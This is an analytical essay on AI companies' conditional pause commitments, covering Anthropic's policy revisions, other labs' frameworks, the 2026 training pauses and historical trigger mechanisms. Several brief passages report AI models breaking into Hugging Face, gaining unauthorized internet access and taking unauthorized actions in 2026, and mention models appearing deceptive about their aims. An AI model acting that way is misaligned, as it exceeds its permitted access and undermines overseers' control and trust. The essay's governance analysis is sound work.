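On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested a simpler measure for the joint limits they were proposing. It came from their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and is called perplexity. A language model reads a text and estimates, at each point, how likely each possible next word or part of a word is. Its perplexity is low if it gave high probabilities to the ones that actually came next:

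perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each correct continuation. If p is always one tenth, the perplexity is 10, and if p is always one fifth, it is 5. Developers already calculate something very similar throughout training, so a limit on perplexity could stop a run before it finished. An inspector with access to the model could check the figure on a text that the developer hadn't seen. Unlike a quiz, perplexity has no pass mark that every good model soon reaches.

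Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the limit could keep improving the abilities that worry people most.

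Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only trigger. Perplexity might still work as an early alarm, like a limit on computing power that adjusts automatically when training methods improve. It would not show which safeguards a model needed, so the parties would still have to judge what a model at a given perplexity could do.

### Have the triggers already fired?

Some people who favour a pause think the dispute over measurement has gone on long enough, and propose "retroactive" if-then commitments. AI companies should ask what conditions for pausing they would have accepted several years ago, check which have since been met, and act as if they had signed such a commitment. Proponents argue that people in 2020 might well have agreed to pause if AI appeared deceptive or misaligned, or pretended to share its developers' aims, and that models have now done these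 things or come close. They conclude that developers should stop until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have put them in place. They also treat uncertainty about whether a model has met a condition as a reason to stop.

The standard for pausing can gradually weaken, because people tend to find a milestone less alarming once a model has reached it, and each small change to a threshold can look reasonable. Comparing the current standard with a commitment written earlier is a way to notice how far it has moved.

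But nobody signed the 2020 commitment, and it was written by people who know which conditions have since come true. Someone else could write a 2020 list in which hardly any of the conditions have been met. Some old triggers were also poor guides to danger. If a model deceives someone in a test but can't do serious harm, it's sensible to revise the trigger, although a company that simply wants to continue would give the same reason for revising it.

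A fairer test uses conditions that people wrote down beforehand. In Karnofsky's list from December 2024, the trigger for basic biological weapons has probably been met, judging by Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview. He wanted strong safeguards in response, with a delay only if they weren't ready. Anthropic had them in place early, apart from the missing filters, so the commitment mostly worked as intended even though there was no pause. It is less clear whether the trigger for AI research has been met. METR's finding concerns Anthropic's early warning threshold, and Karnofsky's is higher because it requires AI that can do the work of whole research teams or dramatically speed up progress.

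The imagined condition about misaligned behaviour fits the events of 2026 better. After that summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. The break-ins therefore led to a partial pause, but each company decided for itself, and only afterwards, how much to slow down and for how long.

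## What happened when AI companies made these commitments?

Anthropic made the clearest promise to pause of any AI company. It has published all nine versions of that promise, issued between September 2023 and July 2026, along with a list of changes. Readers can use these to check what the company promised, when it changed the promise, and how close its models were to a trigger at the time.

### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

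Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training if its models were about to become dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready, except in an "extreme emergency".

In version 2, issued in October 2024, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy such models without adequate safeguards. But it made the exception much wider, where previously it had required something close to a global emergency. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge publicly how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

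Version 2 also made the triggers less automatic. Under the 2023 version, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't justify the extra protection, so it turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and faster preparation. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance and dropped the sixfold safety margin between the warning threshold and the dangerous level of ability. These changes were sensible because fixed tests go out of date and nobody could calculate the margin reliably. But they all gave the company more discretion over whether it had to stop.

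Anthropic took the wording of its policy seriously. After the first year, it listed four ways it had fallen short. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that none of the lapses had made its models much less safe. But it dealt with the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six.

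The policy first made a difference in May 2025, when Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and better protection against theft of the model. About a week earlier, the company had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the more likely danger. This may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before it applied.

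Anthropic considers these safeguards one of the policy's main successes. Staff had to treat them as a condition for launching a model, so the company developed increasingly accurate filters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies now use similar filters. The safeguards placed a reasonable burden on Anthropic, and it didn't have to stop training.

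### Withdrawing the promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new version separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it thought every frontier developer should take. Anthropic put the strictest safety standards in the second group and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

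Anthropic gave three more specific reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so the company could not use them to persuade others of the danger. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. The safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build. For instance, the research organisation RAND had found that no company could yet meet its highest security standard, meant to stop the world's best-equipped hackers, and that meeting it would probably take help from the national security agencies.

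Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for these higher levels. It considered defining them so they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the intent of the policy. A company that only wanted to look committed might have chosen the easy definition, because it could then have kept its promise without doing much.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't a neutral source. His reasons for the revision included the danger of falling behind less careful rivals and the pressure that the promise had put on the people who judged the company's models.

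Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that AI companies are imposing high risk on the world, it may still go ahead, partly on the grounds that its rivals would create much of that risk anyway. If it does, it must explain this reasoning in public, compare its safeguards with those of its competitors, and get the approval of its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The old policy would have required it to reduce the risk from its own models first.

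### What remains of the pause

An appendix to version 3.0 describes two situations in which Anthropic will still delay development and deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, which the company originally defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it will delay its work until it can. But the obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. For example, if the safeguards need a year of work and the nearest rival is three months behind and keeps going, Anthropic would lose its lead after about three months. It could then resume with most of the safeguard work unfinished.

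In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that it has contained the risk. Under this reciprocal commitment, Anthropic will then delay its work until it matches their safety. Companies keep their strongest models secret for months, so strong evidence of either situation will be hard to get.

In April 2026, after some readers wondered whether the new policy left Anthropic free to pause at all, the company clarified in version 3.1 that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic had written that in situations the appendix didn't cover, it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is only an intention to consider pausing, so Anthropic could decide against a pause and still keep its word.

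| Version | When Anthropic would have to pause | What would let it continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Dangerous capability without the matching safeguards | An extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | The same | A rival near the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | It is clearly ahead and can't show that the risk is contained, or its rivals are all safe and it is less so | Losing its lead, or lacking evidence about its rivals |
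| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, with a promise to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | The same |

Version 3.4 was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

### The trigger for AI research

Anthropic's models reached one of the most serious thresholds, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, less than nine months after the company dropped the promise. After revisions in April and July, the threshold is met if the pace of progress across the company doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The July version would not count a case where AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by just as much.

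Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how Anthropic's position changed in the documents for its stock market listing. On 26 October, the company told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

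METR calculated that the unpublished version of Anthropic's August report implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. METR had thought it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

Under version 3.4, meeting this threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats. It also plans to work on better security, test its models' alignment more systematically, and publish the results for outsiders to review. The document recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry: any developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that even a leading state couldn't steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models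 themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic has not promised to stop until it meets that standard.

The appendix doesn't seem to require a pause either. Anthropic says it has met the threshold, but it would have to pause only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor was about to meet it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

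The old policy would probably have been more demanding. Since March 2025, it had included a similar threshold for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress, and it required stricter safeguards at that threshold than Anthropic then had. If that version had still applied in November 2026, Anthropic might have had to show that those safeguards were ready, stop, or declare publicly that a rival's recklessness justified lowering them. It could also have argued that no single model had met the older definition, so a pause wasn't certain.

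Twenty days after announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had caused the delay. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if progress by January wasn't good enough.

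The delay goes further than the policy requires or some observers expected. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had read the company's October listing documents to mean it would host outside evaluators but slow down only if the whole industry did. He also noted that the business plan depended on AI improving AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without this.

However, Amodei does not see the delay as the start of a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He asked Congress to require a waiting period before a much more powerful model could help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he had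 suggested 60 to 90 days for everyone, while Anthropic was trying 14 days by itself.

### Defection, repair or an empty promise?

People disagree about whether the February revision broke Anthropic's promise as the trigger approached, repaired a badly designed policy, or changed a promise that had never been binding. The dates and texts offer some support for all three interpretations.

The dates make defection plausible. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It also said it was changing the policy before it reached the higher levels, where it might be unable to build the required safeguards alone. In other words, Anthropic expected to be unable or unwilling to keep the promise and withdrew it in advance. The compliance condition predicts this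 when the gain from continuing rises and there is no sanction.

But no burdensome obligation was about to take effect that February, at least from the threshold Anthropic named. Crossing it would have required the company to write a detailed case about the risk from misaligned models and how it had reduced that risk. Anthropic had already promised to write risk reports of this kind regardless, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 the same day. The company also announced the revision openly, whereas defection in the race models usually means secretly continuing while others pause, and nobody else had paused.

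The argument for repairing the commitment rests on the company's reasons, which were mostly good. Even early supporters such as METR and Evan Hubinger had not expected voluntary promises alone to be enough. The promise needed changing because it relied on tests that nobody can interpret and required safeguards that may be impossible to build.

The collective-action problem explains less than Anthropic suggests, though, because version 2 already had an exception for it. If a reckless rival had been about to pass a threshold, Anthropic could have lowered its requirements and explained why. The revision shifted the burden of proof. Version 2 required Anthropic to stop unless it could point to a dangerous competitor, whereas version 3 lets it continue unless it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that all of them are safe. As a result, development can now continue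 when the evidence is poor, where version 2 would have required a pause.

A smaller change might have kept the old default and made the exception easier to judge, perhaps by letting an outside body decide whether a rival was reckless. Karnofsky would probably reply that the company would still have been under pressure not to find that its models had crossed the capability threshold. He has a point, but having an outside body judge capabilities as well could have relieved that pressure.

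Critics of the revision complained that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as binding. The texts partly support them. Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment in October 2024 and May 2025, and Hubinger was working there when he published his defence, "RSPs are pauses done right". Someone who chose to work at Anthropic or trusted it because of these statements could reasonably feel misled. But the first version's rules on amendments already let the board change the policy after consulting the trust, so readers could see that Anthropic was free to withdraw the promise. The company had also loosened several parts of the policy before 2026.

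The promise still constrained Anthropic while it was in force. Anthropic built safeguards because the policy required them, and it reported being three days late with its tests. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on the company's judges also makes sense only if people there expected to obey the policy. But Anthropic could change the policy before it became too burdensome.

Repair and anticipated defection are hard to tell apart because both lead a company to withdraw a promise before it falls due. The November delay suggests that Anthropic is willing to give up something for safety without being forced to, which counts against the most cynical view. But the company had replaced a duty to stop with its own decision about whether, when and for how long to stop. Whether Anthropic acted in good faith makes little practical difference to anyone who was relying on the original promise.

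### What the other companies promise

Other companies have promised less, or in looser terms. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was a capability threshold at which the company would pause development, and no company scored above 50 percent for its promise to pause.

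METR's more favourable count that month recorded only whether a policy had a clause on halting development, while these scores reflect how clear and demanding the clause was. Some clauses have exceptions wide enough to cover the situation in which a pause would matter most.

| Company | What it has promised to stop | What could release it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Further development at its highest risk level, until it has specified adequate safeguards | A rival releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
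| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Release of a model at a critical capability level, until it approves the safety case | Other companies not adopting similar protocols |
| Meta (February 2025) | Development of a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, if it can't reduce the risk | A rival's model that already makes the same catastrophe possible |
| xAI (2025) | It "may" temporarily shut down the relevant system | It needs no exception, because it has not promised to stop |

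OpenAI attached the most conditions to its exception. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to lower its requirements only after it has confirmed that a rival has changed the level of risk. It must then announce the reduction publicly, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote more generally in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

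Any of these exceptions might be reasonable for one company, but together they make all the promises depend on the least careful developer. Suppose four companies require safeguards of strength 10, and each reserves the right to lower its standard if a rival does. A fifth company then releases a dangerous model with safeguards of strength 2. If the other four have promised only to stay ahead of the weakest, they can all drop to 3. Each can truthfully say that it is more careful than the fifth company and that its own model adds little to the existing risk.

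OpenAI's exception has a practical advantage over Anthropic's current appendix because it depends on what a rival has released, which outsiders can examine. Anthropic's duty to pause when it is ahead depends on what rivals will soon develop, which Anthropic can only guess.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, but mostly after accidents. OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning in August, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. It paused work again on 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that this second pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted until 1 October.

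Neither pause followed the procedure in OpenAI's framework, which ties a halt in development to a model reaching the highest level of dangerous capability. In both cases, the problem was that a model had gained access it shouldn't have had. A model far below that level can escape a badly secured test, so a rule based on capability might never have stopped this work.

Anthropic's pauses that summer had a similar cause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after disclosing three incidents in July. It also stopped some of the riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic had previously argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. In September, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue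 agent hacks* (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading AI companies to disclose such a pause.

These pauses were well organised for an emergency response. Anthropic used the time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where it trains and tests models. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back. By 1 September most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic had in effect written release conditions, but only after the incidents.

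| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | What caused it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Models' unauthorised actions | Several weeks, longer for some training |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | The break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model's unplanned internet access | 11 days |
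| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse that were not good enough | Until the filters improve |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next generation | No specific incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's pause in releases is the closest of these to a conditional commitment in action. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company's filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need, so it pushed back some launches. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. This is roughly what METR recommended in 2023 for a model without adequate protection against misuse. The delay cost Anthropic some income, but a company can keep training its next model while it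 delays a release.

Delaying pretraining is a bigger sacrifice, because it can affect a company's competitive position. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay halves the company's lead. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people into safety and security work, including some of its model-building teams' most senior leaders.

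Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, and Nolan noted rumours that weekend, unconfirmed by Anthropic, of a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. But the rise gives some reason to doubt that shareholders would punish every delay. They might react differently to one without an end date.

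The delay also resembles the small pause that Geoffrey Irving had suggested to find out what rivals want. Anthropic has stopped one kind of frontier training, moved staff to safety work and left itself free to resume. It is too early to know how its competitors will respond. OpenAI's leaders proposed joint limits the same day, but the company has not announced a matching delay. The day before, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in its Gemini models to AI helping to improve itself.

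No completed pause lasted long enough for a company to lose its place among the leaders. Anthropic's filters and security measures show that a company will adopt safeguards it can afford because it promised to, but no company has yet stopped training for months because a threshold written in advance required it. In January, Anthropic must decide whether its safety work is good enough to begin pretraining. If it isn't, the company can extend the delay and risk falling behind, or lower its standard and begin anyway. Its 2023 policy was supposed to settle much the same choice, but no rule now requires the company to wait.

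## What happened when triggers were pulled in other fields?

Governments sometimes agree on an unpleasant response years in advance, and they have more experience with such promises than AI companies do. European ministers agreed on penalties for overspending, and the US Congress agreed on automatic budget cuts. The naval powers of the 1930s agreed on when they could build bigger battleships, and the UN Security Council agreed on how sanctions on Iran would return. Some of these responses took effect and others didn't, and the firmness of the original promise explains little of the difference.

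### The European deficit limit

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, agreed in 1997, limits a government's yearly deficit to 3 percent of GDP. If a country exceeds the limit, the European Commission reports on it and recommends what to do. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then votes on each step of a process that begins with advice and deadlines and can end in fines.

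Germany and France both exceeded the deficit limit in 2002. The Commission reported on Germany in November 2002 and on France in April 2003 (*The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*). The Council agreed that both deficits were excessive and set deadlines for correcting them. When the deadlines passed, the Commission asked the Council to find that neither country had done enough and to give both formal notice, the last step before fines. On 25 November 2003, the proposals failed to win the required majority in the Council. The Council then put the procedures on hold and relied on the two countries' promises to reduce their deficits.

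The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision to put the procedures on hold, because they had departed from their own rules (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). But the court also found that a failed vote is not a decision, so it could not annul the ministers' failure to act. The procedure could therefore stall whenever a proposal didn't get a majority. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels research centre, told the American broadcaster VOA that the Council still had "the last word" on fines.

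The day after the ruling, the Commission decided to make no further recommendations on France and Germany until the autumn (King 2004, *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*). In 2005 the governments relaxed the pact, giving countries more time to correct a deficit and accepting more reasons for having one.

The penalties failed because a majority of ministers had to vote to punish the two largest economies in the euro area, and those ministers might one day need leniency themselves. Schelling's warning about vague limits doesn't explain the failure, because the limit was a single number and the ministers agreed that both countries had crossed it.

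### Automatic cuts in the United States

Congress has tried to bind itself with automatic spending cuts, known as sequestration. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) describes the first attempt, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985. The act lowered the deficit limit from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too high, the president had to cancel enough spending to close the gap, half of it from defence. Congress exempted Social Security and many programmes for poor people, and could suspend the rule during a war or recession. Senator Phil Gramm later said that he had never wanted the cuts to happen, and that the threat of them was supposed to "force compromise and action".

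An automatic spending cut took effect in 1986, the only significant one before 2013 according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*. That July the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism, because the official who triggered the cuts worked for Congress and so couldn't compel the president to act. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the White House budget office. At the same time, it raised the 1988 deficit limit from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget by two years.

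Even the looser limits didn't hold. In October 1990 the budget office forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion for the coming year, when the limit was $64 billion. The law required cuts of about $83 billion, including 35 percent of the defence spending and 32 percent of the other spending it covered. President George H. W. Bush and Congress instead agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years, and replaced the act's procedures with limits on spending and on new laws that would add to the deficit. The threat of cuts produced a compromise, as Gramm intended, but Congress never made the cuts it had promised.

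Congress did carry out the cuts of 2013. In 2011 it told a joint committee to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings. The committee proposed nothing, which triggered cuts set by a formula. *March 1 Joint Committee Sequestration for Fiscal Year 2013* (2013), from Congress's auditor, GAO, explains the formula. The budget office subtracted 18 percent from the $1.2 trillion to allow for lower interest payments, then divided the rest by nine years to get $109.3 billion a year. In January 2013 Congress postponed the first cut by two months and reduced it to $85.3 billion. President Obama ordered the cut on 1 March, as the law required. Congress then reduced it to about $80 billion through a spending law, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *How $85 Billion Became $80 Billion* explains.

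In dollars, this was nearly the same as the cut that Congress had avoided in 1990. But the budget was now much bigger, so the order took only 7.8 percent of the defence appropriations it covered and 5 percent of most others. A cut of that size was probably easier to accept than to replace, since replacing it required Congress and the president to agree on other savings. The trigger was also hard to manipulate. Under the 1985 act, the government could get below the limit by selling assets or delaying payments until after the August forecast. The 2011 trigger depended only on whether Congress passed a law by a deadline, which it had not done.

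A related rule shows that making cuts automatic doesn't ensure they happen. Since 2010, laws that add to the deficit have been supposed to trigger cuts elsewhere, but Congress has never let these cuts happen, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits*. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* calculates that laws from 2025 would have triggered cuts of up to $200 billion, but lawmakers reset the tally of added deficits to zero. This took 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so the majority needed opposition votes, but neither party had to offer other savings in return.

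### The escalator clause of 1936

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 had the opposite kind of trigger, which released countries from a limit. Britain, France and the United States had agreed to build no battleship over 35,000 tons, but an "escalator clause" let them exceed that limit if a country outside the treaty did. The clause is more like the escape clauses in AI companies' policies than a promise to pause.

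By early 1938 Britain had reports that Japan, which had not signed the treaty, was building or planning larger ships. The naval history site Navy General Board says there was no solid evidence. Japan refused a formal request for assurances, although its ambassador in London asked what assurances would be enough, according to an American diplomat's report to Washington, *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*. The newspaper report *NAVY STRENGTH* describes the note in which Britain then invoked the clause, citing both the rumoured ships and Japan's refusal.

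After three months of talks, the three countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons on 30 June. Britain had wanted a lower limit, but the minister for the navy told Parliament that this was the lowest figure the parties would accept (Hansard, 1938). He said that Britain would keep to 40,000 tons for the present and hoped the other European powers would too. The rumours about Japan were correct. The battleship Yamato, which Japan had begun building in 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons, so even the higher limit was too low to match it.

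The clause took effect within months, on evidence that would have persuaded almost no one to stop building. It required neither proof nor a majority, and it let the signatories do something they already had reason to do. AI companies' escape clauses will probably be just as easy to use. But the naval powers at least had to consult one another and ended up with a new common limit, while a company can use its escape clause without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

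### How sanctions returned to Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Restoring the sanctions would normally have required a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto, so the council wrote a "snapback" into the resolution that endorsed the deal. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, explains that any party to the deal could report a significant breach. The council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If that resolution failed, including by veto, the old sanctions returned automatically.

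France, Germany and Britain reported a breach by Iran on 28 August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes for continuing the relief, nine against and two abstentions. Russia and China voted in favour, but the resolution needed nine votes to pass. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

The sanctions returned automatically, but the decision to report a breach was political, and the Europeans took a long time to make it. France said that Iran had stopped keeping its commitments in 2019. China blamed the United States, which had left the deal in 2018. The Europeans offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks, cooperated with inspectors and dealt with its stockpile of enriched uranium. They may have acted when they did because their power to restore the sanctions was about to expire. Anadolu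 Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports Russia's view that the resolution ended on 18 October 2025.

The snapback also restored a panel of experts to report on violations, but the council never reached the unanimous agreement needed to appoint its members (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 council members supported it. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* that the sanctions remain in force, while Russia calls their return illegal. By October, the United States was looking for a substitute for the panel (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). An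 automatic pause in AI development would have the same weakness if the parties still had to approve the inspectors after it began.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Governments chose the deficit and tonnage limits themselves. With AI, the parties also face a danger whose starting point nobody knows. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this uncertainty matters a great deal. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost a large sum. Before buying, the players announced how many chips the group should buy and pledged their own share, but neither announcement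 was binding.

Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. The groups needed 150 chips when the threshold was known. When it wasn't, a computerised wheel set it between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed. The loss was €15 when it was known, and between €10 and €20 when it wasn't.

| What the players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips pledged per group | Average chips bought |
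|---|---|---|---|
| Both the threshold and the loss | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| Only the threshold | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| Only the loss | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

When the threshold was uncertain, only four of the 20 groups bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and none of the four avoided it. Players in the 20 groups proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than players who knew the threshold, but then bought about half as much. At least three quarters of them broke their pledges. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Two groups failed, each because one member broke a pledge.

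The payoffs explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players each buy 15 chips. The tenth player can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15, so keeping the pledge is the better choice. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by at most one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player, and every chip also returns 5 cents, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group. Everyone would be €14 better off if all of them bought every chip than if nobody bought any, but each would rather leave the expensive ones to the others. In the compliance condition, this uncertainty reduces d, the danger that one party adds by defecting.

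Less uncertainty about the threshold does less harm to cooperation. In a later experiment, reported in Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, cooperation fell sharply as uncertainty grew past roughly a predicted level. With the payoffs above, that level should be a range of possible thresholds about 16 chips wide, for example from 142 to 158. Better evidence about where AI becomes dangerous might therefore do little to improve cooperation until it is quite precise. But the parties may not need to agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, since uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

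Writing an exact trigger into an agreement doesn't solve this problem. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when everyone knows where the catastrophe begins, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because whoever crosses the line suffers for it. But crossing an agreed limit on computing power brings only the penalties that the other parties impose. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions on countries that stay outside an agreement, as in the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

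The experiments were short games with small stakes, and all the players knew the same odds. Each player could contribute only once, whereas real companies and governments can watch one another and respond.

### Which triggers took effect

The escalator clause was easy to use because it loosened a limit. For the triggers that imposed a burden, the outcome depended mostly on what happened if the parties couldn't agree and on how badly the voting parties wanted to avoid the response.

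| Trigger | If nobody could agree | Who bore the burden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU deficit limit, 2003 | No penalty | France and Germany, which were members of the Council | Procedure stalled, rules relaxed in 2005 |
| US deficit limit, 1990 | Cuts of about a third | Programmes that Congress itself funded | Congress replaced the cuts with another plan |
| US savings deadline, 2013 | Cuts of mostly 5 to 8 percent | The same | Cuts took effect, a little late and a little smaller |
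| US rule on new laws, 2025 | Cuts of up to $200 billion | The same | Congress cancelled the cuts |
| UN snapback, 2025 | Sanctions returned | Iran, which had no vote in the council | Sanctions returned, without UN monitors |

An automatic response survives if the people who could cancel it disagree about what should replace it, or if they don't bear its burden. Iran couldn't cancel the response it faced because it had no vote and its supporters had too few. Congress could always rewrite its own rules, and it accepted the cuts only when they were fairly small. This supports Schelling's advice to divide a large promise into smaller ones.

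Most AI companies' promises resemble the European pact, because the people who would bear the burden of a pause must first decide that it is due. Under a pause modelled on the snapback, by contrast, a developer's permission to train stronger models would lapse after a warning unless a majority of the parties voted to renew it.

However, letting every party issue a warning would be riskier with AI than it was with Iran. A company in third place might report the leader's model as dangerous just to gain time, especially if the leader had to stop first. An outside assessor would have less reason to do this, though the parties might fight over who appoints one.

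### Why AI is a harder case

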